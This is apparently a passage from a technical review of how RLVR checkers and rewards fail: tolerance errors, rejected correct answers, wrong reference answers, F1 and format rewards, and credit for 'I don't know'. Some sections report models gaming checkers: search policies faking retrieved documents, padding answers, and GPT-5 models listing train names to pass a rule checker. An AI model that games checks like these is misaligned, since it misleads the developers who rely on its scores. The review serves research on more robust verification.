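The tolerance is meant to allow for rounding, and a relative tolerance permits larger differences for larger numbers. With t = 0.0001 and a reference answer of 10,000, the permitted difference is 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1, so the checker accepts 10,001, which differs by exactly 1. For a reference answer of 9,999, the permitted difference is 0.9999, so it rejects 10,000. For 1,000,000, it accepts any answer within 100.

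This matters because counting problems have integer answers, often large ones, and being off by one is a common mistake. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audited four checkers, including one with this tolerance, which it tested on 1,287 answers that were off by one. That checker accepted every answer when the reference was 10,000 or more and none when the reference was smaller, so its overall false-positive rate of 16% doesn't apply to either group.

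A wider tolerance would accept more wrong answers. To accept 0.333 for 1/3, t must be at least 0.001, but then 1,001 is also accepted for 1,000. A safer rule is to require equality when the reference answer is an integer and allow rounding otherwise.

### When exact match works

Exact match works if the question has one correct answer that is short, fixed in form and hard to guess, and if the stored answer is right. The AIME is close to ideal because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so there is nothing to round or rearrange, and a random guess has a one in a thousand chance of being correct.

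*DeepSeek-R1* became well known in January 2025 for its work on this kind of problem. Earlier projects had trained on matched answers, but Gupta and Joshi credit DeepSeek with popularising the approach. For mathematics, DeepSeek chose problems with deterministic results. Each training step used 16 responses to each of 32 questions, and training ran for 10,400 steps. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose to 77.9%. It reached 86.7%, well above the average human competitor, when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each problem.

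DeepSeek avoided learned reward models because of reward hacking, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates training. This argument for exact match applied only to questions whose answers a rule could check. DeepSeek did use learned reward models to train the final DeepSeek-R1 model on general requests such as writing, where no rule could score the response. It added these preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the second round of reinforcement learning, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. Between the two rounds, DeepSeek also collected reasoning examples to train the model on directly. For some examples that its rules could not check, it had another model, DeepSeek-V3, compare the responses with the reference answers.

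Multiple-choice questions meet every condition except being hard to guess. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) removed the options from ten-option mathematics and engineering questions. OpenAI's o3 fell from 69.1% to 57.2%, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B from 69.3% to 53.7%. Blind guessing explains only part of the difference. If o3 could solve 57.2% of the questions unaided and guessed on the rest, it would score about 61.5%. The remainder probably comes from working backwards from the options, which the researchers observed in one of Qwen3-235B's solutions.

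Guessable answers also seem to make poor training material. The same researchers wrote questions on matched topics in several answer formats and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each format. The model trained on multiple-choice questions averaged 25.2% across their benchmarks, compared with 31.2% for the one trained on numerical answers. It scored lower even on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, with 29.3% against 43.5%. A likely reason is that a model can guess the correct letter, so training often rewards reasoning that did not lead to the answer.

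### Rewriting the right answer

Measuring false negatives normally requires a person or a strong model to decide which rejected responses were correct. Xin's audit instead rewrites a reference answer in ways that cannot change its meaning, such as adding a full stop or replacing `\frac` with `\dfrac`, so any rejection is a false negative. The audit also makes changes that do alter the meaning, such as adding 1, and if the checker accepts the result, that is a false positive.

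Xin used 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic because sets and intervals hardly occur in the existing datasets. Xin then applied 43 kinds of rewrite and ran four checkers, which gave 307,420 verdicts. The headline figures include each checker's results only on the forms it is meant to handle, so a checker that doesn't extract answers isn't penalized for failing on a boxed one. Two of the four checkers are configurations of math-verify, a widely used Hugging Face library.

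| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Rewrites that got a verdict | Accepted, of those with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser of the kind used for *DeepSeekMath* | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
| String, then number, then SymPy | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| math-verify reading LaTeX (the default) | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| math-verify reading plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |

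Xin counts crashes separately from rejections. The checker in the second row rejected no equivalent answers, but it crashed or failed to parse the input on 12.7% of them. Crashes and rejections need different repairs, and if they were counted together, a checker that crashed on every wrong answer would appear to have rejected them all correctly. In training, a policy gets the same reward for a crash as for a rejection if the training code scores a crash as 0.

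Whether a checker accepts an unreduced fraction like 12/36 depends on its implementation. The default math-verify configuration accepted all 2,062 unreduced fractions in the audit. The string normaliser rejected all of them, though it isn't meant to handle them. The checker that tries three methods crashed on every one, even though a numerical comparison would have shown that the two values were equal.

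Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in math-verify's default configuration and 74.1% in the plain-expression configuration. Both configurations accept `\frac{1}{2}` but reject the same fraction followed by a full stop or a line break. Hugging Face had earlier reported that one evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers, and blamed the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. If Xin's breakdown applies there too, stripping whitespace and punctuation from the ends of the string before parsing would prevent many of those rejections.

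The two math-verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the 31,266 rewrites. The comparison is a little unfair, because about 8,300 of the rewrites are in forms that the plain-expression configuration is not meant to handle. But even if the two disagreed on all of these, they still disagreed on at least about 32% of the rest. A benchmark score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the checker and its configuration, and Xin notes that papers almost never do.

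A high acceptance rate does not show that a checker is accurate, because a checker that accepted everything would score 100%. The checker that accepted every rewrite it judged also accepts 10,001 for 10,000. Xin also weights each kind of rewrite without regard to how often models produce it. Few models put a full stop inside the box, so math-verify's 79.9% does not mean that training with it loses a fifth of all correct responses. Without the synthetic answers, the range narrows to between 57.5% and 88.3%, and the top two checkers change places.

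### Which correct responses checkers reject in practice

The largest count of correct answers rejected among real responses comes from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times, and scored the answers with Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker common in RLVR software. The checker rejected about 226,000 responses with a boxed answer. Two language models then reviewed the rejections, and a response counted as correct only if both accepted it. By that standard, 87,000 of the rejected responses, or 38.5%, were correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake.

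This figure is a share of the rejected responses, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all responses. The 87,000 wrongly rejected responses are less than 9% of the roughly one million total. If the checker accepted most of the others, its false-negative rate was about 10%, close to the 10.4% that Gupta and Joshi cite for a rule-based checker on 500 MATH problems. So a checker can accept about nine in ten correct responses even when more than a third of its rejections are wrong.

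Xu and colleagues sorted the causes of these false rejections into seven classes. The most common was natural language in the response or the reference answer. One problem asks whether a stopped clock or a slow one shows the correct time more often. The reference answer is the sentence "A stopped clock shows the correct time more often", and the model boxed only the word "stopped". Formatting differences, such as spaces, units or a missing "x =", came second. Differences in notation came third, such as a response of k < −5 when the reference answer is the interval (−∞, −5). Other correct responses listed the same solutions in a different order or used another letter for an arbitrary constant.

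Some of the categories are generous. In one example, 1.3% counts as equivalent to 1.27%, which would be wrong if the question asked for two decimal places. The two reviewing models were given the question, so they could take this into account.

Writing a rule for each of these cases would take too long. TinyV instead adds a judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that receives the question, the reference answer and the extracted answer. The judge runs only when Prime Verifier rejects a response, so training took only 6% longer. A version that reasoned before giving its verdict produced similar results but took almost three times as long.

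Xu and colleagues trained two models on 5,000 problems chosen because the rule-based checker had made false negatives on them. Adding TinyV raised the average over four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 57.2% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that the researchers chose because Prime Verifier had wrongly rejected an answer to each. The two models gained 10.0 and 6.4 points on that set, but an average of only 0.2 and 1.6 points on the other three benchmarks. Those three may understate the benefit because Prime Verifier also did the final scoring, so a model that had learned to answer in words would lose marks.

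The experiment also suggests that training only on questions that are easy to check lowers accuracy. With the same rule-based checker, Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math after training on 5,000 easy-to-check questions, and 58.6% after training on the harder-to-check ones, even though many of the rewards in the second run were wrong.

A judge that reviews only the answers a checker rejects can turn rejections into acceptances, but it cannot correct the checker's false positives and may add some of its own. Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues do not report TinyV's false-positive rate.

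*StudyBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can learn olympiad skills from textbooks, uses the same two-stage arrangement but draws the opposite conclusion about training. Its rules accepted 739 of 6,720 answers to parts of problems, and a language model then accepted another 1,753 that the rules had rejected. The rules therefore caught only 29.65% of the accepted answers. *StudyBench* still uses the rules alone as the training reward and keeps the language model for the leaderboard, on the untested assumption that the rules almost never accept a wrong answer. Whether this justifies rejecting about 70% of the correct answers depends on how badly a policy would exploit the language model if it provided the reward.

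### Answers that are mathematical objects

Some answers have no fixed form at all. Aggarwal and colleagues built a benchmark and a training set, both named Principia, from problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. They give three examples of equivalent answers that SymPy failed to match:

- The reference answer was −4ni, with the imaginary unit in upright type, and the response was −4in.
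- The two answers were the same probability density, but with the factors in a different order and the constant 2π in a different place.
- The reference answer was an infinite product over n, preceded by the words "The generating function is". The response was the same product over m, without the words.

To find out whether a judge would do better, the researchers collected 200 responses on which math-verify and o3 disagreed. Math-verify had accepted half of them and o3 the other half. Two people assessed each response, and on the 168 where they agreed, o3 was right 94% of the time and math-verify 6%. The sample leaves out every response on which math-verify and o3 agreed, so these percentages don't measure overall accuracy.

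In this sample, math-verify also accepted wrong answers, a less familiar problem than rejecting correct ones. The reported precision and recall imply that it wrongly accepted 88 of the 168 responses and wrongly rejected 70. Because the researchers chose equal numbers of each kind of disagreement, these counts do not show how common false acceptances are. But the near-perfect precision of rule-based checkers was measured on simpler answers and may not carry over to matrices and piecewise functions.

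The researchers then trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on two sets of problems with three evaluators. Before training, the model averaged 13.3% across their benchmarks.

| Training problems | math-verify | general-verifier (a small trained judge) | GPT-OSS-120B (a large general model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, mostly short numerical answers | 28.7% | 29.9% | 30.5% |
| Principia, mathematical objects | 16.3% | 9.5% | 31.8% |

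The choice of evaluator hardly mattered for short answers, where math-verify came within 2 points of the large judge, but it determined whether training worked at all when the answers were mathematical objects. It also affected performance on problems with simple answers. The model's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 12.5% to 5.5% after training on Principia problems scored by math-verify, but rose to 22.7% when GPT-OSS-120B scored them. The small judge did even worse than math-verify, so replacing rules with a model does not guarantee improvement.

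The training set may favour GPT-OSS-120B because that model wrote the problems and answered each one eight times, and the reference answer was the one that at least five of the eight attempts agreed on. The model also decided which attempts were equivalent. It sometimes matched a first answer with a second and the second with a third, but not the first with the third, so the researchers had to add a procedure to resolve such cases. This shared origin alone cannot explain the AIME gain, because people wrote that competition's answers.

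### Wrong and incomplete reference answers

Even a perfect comparison fails if the reference answer is wrong. The checker then rejects every correct response to the question and rewards any response that gives the same wrong answer. If the reference gives only one of several valid answers, the checker rejects the other valid answers but does not reward wrong ones.

A reference answer can also be less accurate than the response. In one problem that Xu and colleagues collected, one worker needs 12 days for a job and another needs 14, and the question is how long they need together. The model gave the exact answer, 84/13 days, but the reference answer is rounded to 6.46. The two differ by about 0.02%, so even a relative tolerance of 0.0001 (0.01%) would reject the exact answer.

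Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found correct answers marked wrong in a dataset that was supposed to contain only wrong answers. To study training on bad labels, other researchers had built the dataset from a model's failed attempts at DeepScaleR problems. Of the first 20 answers Zhu and Kang looked at, 8 were correct. They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, and used math-verify and a GPT-5 judge to compare the dataset's answers with those lists. They discarded 16.4% of the dataset as correct or possibly correct. Incomplete reference answers affected 9.0% of the dataset, and most of the other discarded answers came from failures to recognise equivalent forms.

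These percentages apply to problems on which a model's answer had been marked wrong. Errors in the reference answers are concentrated in such problems, so the share among all DeepScaleR problems must be lower. But the procedure may have missed some correct answers, because 8 in 20 is more than chance would normally produce if the true share were 16.4%. A manual check of 100 of the judge's final decisions found no errors.

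Outside mathematics, reference answers can be much worse. Zhu and Kang checked a sample of 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and had to correct 372 of them (62%). One researcher proposed each correction and a second verified it. Questions in ordinary language are often ambiguous, and whether a query is right can depend on details of the data that the annotator never looked at. Small, heavily used benchmarks also contain errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found faults in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval.

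Zhu and Kang argue that checker errors are often fixable engineering problems, while wrong annotations are the lasting obstacle. Xin's full stops and line breaks are fixable, but the Principia answers are harder because nobody has written rules that recognise all the forms a piecewise function can take. Wrong reference answers are harder to notice than either problem, since correctly comparing two strings doesn't reveal that the stored one is wrong.

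## How superficial matches earn full marks

A checker can work exactly as its designer intended and still reward the wrong thing. It checks a final answer, a set of words or a list of labels, which is only part of what the designer wanted, and a response can get that part right without the rest. This section covers these errors, not those caused by loose tolerances, incomplete test suites or judges that accept empty responses.

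### Right answers from flawed reasoning

How often flawed reasoning reaches the right answer depends mostly on how many answers are plausible. Suppose a policy can properly solve 10% of a set of questions and guesses at random on the rest.

| Form of the answer | Responses accepted | Share of those that are lucky guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 55% | 82% |
| One of four options | 32.5% | 69% |
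| A digit from 0 to 9 | 19% | 47% |
| An integer from 0 to 999 | 10.1% | 0.9% |

Real models do better than random guessing, because even a bad argument usually rules out some answers. The last row is reassuring only for a single attempt. Someone who guesses the answer to an AIME problem at random 1,024 times has a 64% chance of being right at least once.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the 2024 AIME. The problem concerns rhombuses with their corners on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1 and their diagonals crossing at the origin. It asks for the greatest number that is less than BD², the squared length of one diagonal, for every such rhombus. The model Qwen2.5-32B wrongly claimed that the rhombus must be a square. It then put the crossing point of the diagonals at (a/2,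 a/2), where a is the length of the diagonal, instead of at the origin. Substituting that point into the equation gave a² = 480, which is the correct answer. The two mistakes happen to cancel, because a square with its corners on this hyperbola has BD² = 960 and the misplaced point halves it.

This matters for a dispute about what RLVR teaches. Researchers often report Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts is right. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained with RLVR beat their untrained versions at K = 1, but that the untrained versions caught up and overtook them at large K. They concluded that training only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce. Wen and colleagues reply that many of the untrained model's late successes are lucky. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the written reasoning), counts an attempt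 only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. With G sampled responses, of which D meet both conditions,

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. Pass@K is the same formula with D replaced by the number of right answers. If four of eight responses have the right answer but only one has sound reasoning, Pass@2 is 79% and CoT-Pass@2 is 25%.

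Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with the version that *DAPO* had trained on answers alone. An 8-billion-parameter judge model checked each solution three times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the untrained model caught up on Pass@K as before, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024. The gap was smaller on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics problems and free-form answers.

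#### Why an answer-only reward can favour sound reasoning

Their explanation is a short calculation. Let p be the share of responses with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. The mean score in a large group is μ = pα + (1 − p)β. With σ for the standard deviation, GRPO gives the two kinds of response average advantages of

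(α − μ)/σ = (1 − p)(α − β)/σ for sound reasoning, and

(β − μ)/σ = −p(α − β)/σ for unsound reasoning.

If sound reasoning reaches the correct answer more often than unsound reasoning (α > β), training makes sound reasoning more probable on average, even though nobody checks it. Answers that are easy to guess weaken this effect without reversing it. For example, suppose 20% of responses use sound reasoning (p = 0.2) and 90% of those succeed (α = 0.9). If unsound reasoning succeeds 10% of the time, the average advantages are +1.46 for sound reasoning and −0.36 for unsound reasoning. On a yes/no question, where unsound reasoning succeeds half the time, they shrink to +0.65 and −0.16.

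The result follows almost directly from the assumption that α exceeds β, and it only describes averages. An unsound response that reaches the right answer still gets the same positive advantage as a sound one. Grouping all unsound reasoning together also hides any bad method that works reliably on the training questions, as cancelling the sixes does for 16/64. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail, in which case training would reinforce the errors.

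#### The evidence against

The same paper contains some of the counter-evidence. When Wen and colleagues repeated the *DAPO* training, the policy learned to answer most training questions correctly nearly every time. After 400 steps, however, the judge still marked the reasoning as flawed in about 30% of the right answers to a typical one of these questions. Answer matching cannot correct the flawed reasoning, because a group in which every answer is right produces no update.

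The finding also didn't extend to every model. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B started from a model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and RLVR gave it no clear advantage at large K in mathematics, even on CoT-Pass@K. A related model did improve at large K on programming problems, where scoring involves running the code and lucky answers are rarer.

The judge is another weakness. The researchers inspected cases where it had rejected all of the reasoning behind a right answer, which tests for wrongful rejections more than wrongful acceptances. They acknowledge that the trained model may only have learned to write reasoning in which this judge finds no error. To test the reasoning without the judge, they fine-tuned the untrained model on responses from successive stages of training. Later responses made better training data, including those the judge had marked as flawed, and data from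 the finished model reproduced almost all of its single-attempt accuracy. So something in the reasoning had improved, but this doesn't establish that each step was valid.

The same calculation is consistent with Yu and colleagues' puzzle experiments, in which the written reasoning often stopped affecting the answer. A reward for correct answers favours sound reasoning only to the extent that such reasoning makes a correct answer more likely. When a model can reach the answer without sound reasoning, α and β are close and the reward no longer favours it.

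### Partial credit for shared words

Because exact match rejects correct answers that are worded differently, many developers of search agents, models that look things up before answering, reward overlapping words instead. The usual measure is F1, which *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) defines on sets of words. If G is the set of words in the response, T the set in the reference answer and C the words they share, then precision is P = |C|/|G|, recall is R = |C|/|T|, and

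F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

Containment match, a looser alternative to exact match, gives a score of 1 if the reference answer appears anywhere in the response. The table shows all three for the question "Which team won Super Bowl 50?", with the reference answer "Denver Broncos".

| Response | Exact match | Containment match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| not Denver Broncos | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| the Broncos | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
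| Denver Nuggets (a basketball team) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

For "not Denver Broncos", two of the three words match, so P = 2/3, R = 1 and F1 = 0.80. "The Broncos" is an acceptable answer but scores only 0.67, because it contains half of the reference answer. Even that score depends on SQuAD's rule of deleting articles. *Rethinking the Design* lowercases and removes punctuation but keeps articles, so "the Broncos" would get 0.50, the same as the basketball team.

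Training gives a policy no incentive to add "not" to the answer, since the answer would earn full marks without it. Hedging is a more realistic danger. Suppose the policy answers "Denver Broncos" half the time and "Carolina Panthers" the other half. Its average score is 0.50, but "Denver Broncos or Carolina Panthers" would earn 0.57 whichever team won.

#### Does partial credit train better search agents?

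Studies disagree on whether F1 is the better reward. *R1-Searcher* (2025) and Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, found that it was, while Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, found it worse unless they added penalties. The table gives the share of test questions that each trained policy answered with an exact match, averaged over benchmarks.

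| Study and size of policy | Exact match as reward | F1 as reward | F1 with an extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R1-Searcher*, 7 billion parameters | 36.3% | 53.0% | not tested |
| Xu, Lu and colleagues, 7 billion | 42.2% | 39.1% | 42.9% |
| Xu, Lu and colleagues, 3 billion | 29.7% | 28.8% | 32.1% |
| Jayadas and colleagues, 0.8 billion | 27.1% | 30.5% | 30.7% |

The large difference in *R1-Searcher* comes from two of its three benchmarks. On the third, HotpotQA, the policy trained on exact match was only 3 points behind. The comparison used a single training run for each reward.

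Xu, Lu and colleagues found that the policy trained on F1 gave a final answer less and less often, though its accuracy on the questions it did answer held up. They attribute this to missing and wrong answers both scoring 0, so that the reward does nothing to discourage leaving a question unanswered. This can't be the whole explanation, because exact match also scores both the same way and the policy trained on it did better. When they subtracted 0.1 if the policy made no search and another 0.1 if it gave no answer, the F1-trained policy overtook the exact-match policy at both sizes. Before its answer rate collapsed, the original F1 policy also gave slightly longer answers than the exact-match policy, with a mean length of 2.85 against 2.42. This would fit some hedging, but the extra length could have other causes.

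Jayadas and colleagues ran the most careful comparison, with three random seeds for each reward and more than 51,000 test questions. Up to step 180, the last step that all nine runs reached, exact match came last with every seed. If the three rewards were equally good, the chance of a reward named in advance coming last with all three seeds would be 1 in 27. Over the full runs, which differed in length, exact match came last with two of the three seeds, so it may only be slower to improve at first.

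The researchers suspect that exact match gave the small model too little to learn from. At the start of training, under 5% of the model's attempts matched the reference answer, and they sampled five responses per question. If every question were equally hard, about 79% of groups would contain no match and produce no update, whereas F1 would still score near misses above nonsense. They did not record how much scores varied within groups, so this explanation is untested. On questions that need several facts, the exact-match policy failed to finish 22.8% of its attempts, compared with 12.7% for the F1 policy. Its answers weren't generally worse, though. Every policy did best with two searches, and among attempts that finished after two, the exact-match policy was the most accurate of the three.

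Partial credit therefore seems to help when exact matches are too rare to learn from, but nobody has explained why it makes some policies stop answering. The F1 policy of Jayadas and colleagues kept answering, even though it had no safeguard against this problem.

Containment match has a more predictable flaw, because adding text to an answer can raise its score but never lower it. *R1-Searcher* reports that policies trained on this reward often wrote long answers with irrelevant material around the correct one. *ZeroSearch* (2025) describes the same padding under a reward it calls exact match, and cites it as the reason for switching to F1. Padding can't raise a true exact-match score, so that reward was probably a containment match. F1 limits the problem, since a twelve-word response that contains the correct two-word answer scores only 0.29.

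### Paying for format

Many rewards include a term for format, so that the checker can find the answer. They differ in how they score a well-formed wrong answer. *DeepResearcher* (2025) gives −1 for a malformed response and the F1 score otherwise, so a well-formed wrong answer gets 0. One of the three rewards that Jayadas and colleagues tested gives such an answer 0.1.

The 0.1 format reward was enough to make training curves misleading. At the first measurement, the three policies matched the reference answer equally often, yet their average rewards were 0.045 with exact match, 0.072 with F1 and 0.113 with F1 plus the format reward. With one seed, the policy that received the format reward later reached the highest training reward of the three but the lowest peak rate of exact matches. A rising reward curve may therefore reflect only that a policy has learned where to put its answer.

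The 0.1 reward for a valid answer also creates an odd incentive, because it applies only when the answer shares no words with the reference. A 30-word answer that contains the correct one-word answer has an F1 of about 0.06, so it scores less than a valid answer with no correct words. The reward did no visible harm to the final policies, though. With one seed, it came with a rise in the share of valid answers from 89% to 98% and a 0.9-point rise in exact match, which is within the variation between seeds.

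Format checks can also reward faked versions of the behaviour they were meant to encourage. In *R1-Searcher*, the search system places retrieved documents between two markers. Some policies learned to write the markers and the "documents" themselves without sending a query, and the developers repeatedly tightened the format rules to stop this and other exploits.

A format can become more common during training even when the reward function doesn't score it. Xu, Lu and colleagues prompted the policy to reason inside special tags. In the ten steps before one run collapsed, responses with more tags tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.43, against roughly zero in a stable run), and the number of tags then surged. They infer that training reinforced the tags as if they had caused the higher scores. Ten steps is limited evidence for that, but training with a prompt that left out the tags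 was more stable and gave slightly better results.

### Listing the examples instead of finding the rule

Some tasks ask for a general rule but check it only on the examples provided. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied train puzzles of this kind in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, labels every train as eastbound or westbound, and asks for a short logical rule that captures the pattern behind the labels. A good answer might be that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. The checker applies the proposed rule to the trains in the puzzle and accepts it if it gets every label right.

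A response that only states "train0 is eastbound, train3 is eastbound" and so on also passes, even though it contains no rule and could not classify a new train. GPT-5 mini sometimes answered this way. GPT-5 produced a disguised version. It has the form of a rule, but it says a train is eastbound if it has the car named car0_1 or any other car on a list of names.

#### Renaming the objects

Helff and colleagues detect the shortcut by renaming every train and car in the puzzle, keeping the colours and other properties the same, and running the checker again on the model's original answer. The renamed puzzle is isomorphic to the original, meaning it has the same logical structure, so the rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because no train is now called train0. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle but fails on the renamed one. The test doesn't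 require a second answer from the model or access to its reasoning. It also catches the disguised version, which a ban on bare lists would miss.

They tested 16 model configurations, the newest from 2025, on 1,000 puzzles at 20 difficulty levels. The table shows the share of puzzles each model answered with a shortcut. The last column shows the share of the hardest puzzles on which the model's rule still held after renaming.

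| Model | Levels 1–5 | Levels 6–10 | Levels 11–15 | Levels 16–20 | Solved, levels 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 0% | 0.4% | 9.2% | 23.6% | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0% | 0% | 5.6% | 7.2% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0% | 14.8% | 58.8% | 73.6% | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 2% |

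The original checker would have ranked these models in almost reverse order on the hardest puzzles. The share it accepts, which is the sum of the last two columns, is about 77% for GPT-5 nano, 68% for GPT-5 mini at high effort and 50% for GPT-5.

Shortcuts became more common as puzzles got harder, and GPT-5 mini used more of them when given more computation for reasoning. Models seem to fall back on the list when they can't find the rule, which would explain why GPT-5, the best at finding rules, rarely needed it.

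#### Whether training causes it

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcut to RLVR because it never appeared in models trained without RLVR, such as GPT-4o and the Ministral family. This comparison is weaker than it seems, partly because OpenAI hasn't published how it trained the GPT-5 models, so the classification is partly presumed. Also, between 39% and 53% of the Ministral models' answers weren't valid logic, so they had fewer chances to pass, with or without the shortcut. Two models that certainly had RLVR, OLMo-3 7B and 32B, used no shortcuts, while OLMo-3.1, which had the same kind of training for longer, used 13. RLVR evidently doesn't always produce the shortcut, though more of it may make the shortcut more likely.

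Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the train puzzles for about 500 steps, one with the original checker as the reward and one with the renaming check. With the original checker, scores on original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept climbing while the renamed score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the renaming check, the two scores stayed together. Since only the checker differed, the original checker's blind spot very likely caused the shortcut, at least in a model of this size on this kind of puzzle.

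Renaming catches only answers that depend on names. A response could describe each eastbound train by its particular combination of colours and lengths, and it would still pass after renaming, even though it is no more general than a list of the trains. Testing the rule on trains the model has never seen would catch both kinds of answer.

### Why a right-or-wrong score rewards guessing

A lucky guess and a known answer look the same to a checker. Suppose a model's best answer has a probability p of being right. Under a 0/1 score, giving that answer earns

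p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing is never worse, and it is better whenever p is above zero. Someone who has no idea of a person's birthday should still name a date, for an expected score of 1/365.

A penalty changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering earns p − (1 − p)L, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the designer sets that expression equal to t and solves for L:

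L = t/(1 − t).

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose that benchmarks state a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt. A confidence threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% a penalty of 3 and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. (Their preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for 75% as 2.) Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

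Such grading can favour the less reliable of two models. In a follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5 mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. They also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of 2025. Each model answered twice and withheld its answer if the two disagreed. Both errors and accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard.

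The follow-up replaces the penalty with a credit, giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for "I don't know". The threshold is the same, because answering gives an expected reward of p, the probability of being right, and declining gives t. The two versions are equivalent under GRPO, since one is a shifted and rescaled copy of the other.

### Training with a reward for "I don't know"

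In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO on a three-level reward: +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. This corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. They also trained the same models with a two-level reward that treated "I don't know" as wrong. The table gives averages over four question-answering benchmarks.

| Model | Reward | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
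|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with retrieved documents | untrained | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| | two levels | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| | three levels | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, without documents | untrained | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| | two levels | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| | three levels | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The two-level reward almost eliminated "I don't know" responses, as the derivation predicts. For Qwen, it also produced more wrong answers than before training. The three-level reward lowered accuracy by 8 to 10 points relative to the two-level one, but reduced wrong answers by far more. Qwen's accuracy fell 10 points while its wrong answers fell 58, so only about 15% of the answers it withheld would have been right, well below the 50% at which answering becomes worthwhile. This estimate is approximate because it compares two separately trained models. R-Tuning,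 which teaches a model by example to say "I don't know", was less selective. It reduced Qwen's wrong answers to 11.3%, similar to the three-level reward, but left only 9.8% right.

GRPO applies the threshold within each group. An "I don't know" that earns credit t gets a positive advantage exactly when t is larger than the share of right answers among the responses that attempted an answer. If t is 50%, this happens whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones.

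Early in training, a group may contain no right answers, and any credit for abstaining, however small, then exceeds the reward for answering. With seven wrong answers and one "I don't know", the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct answer would get among seven wrong ones. *KARL* (2026) reports that such groups at first dominate what the policy learns about abstaining, and that a fixed three-level reward can make it abstain so often that its accuracy stops improving. Lowering the credit doesn't help in these groups, because the advantage formula rescales it.

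One response is to vary the credit for declining to answer from question to question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) estimates how likely a search agent is to answer each question correctly and gives more credit for declining the harder ones. It sets a small minimum for the estimate so that the agent does not give up on hard questions too soon, and it lowers the credit further if the policy starts to decline too often. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate credits for declining could cut wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

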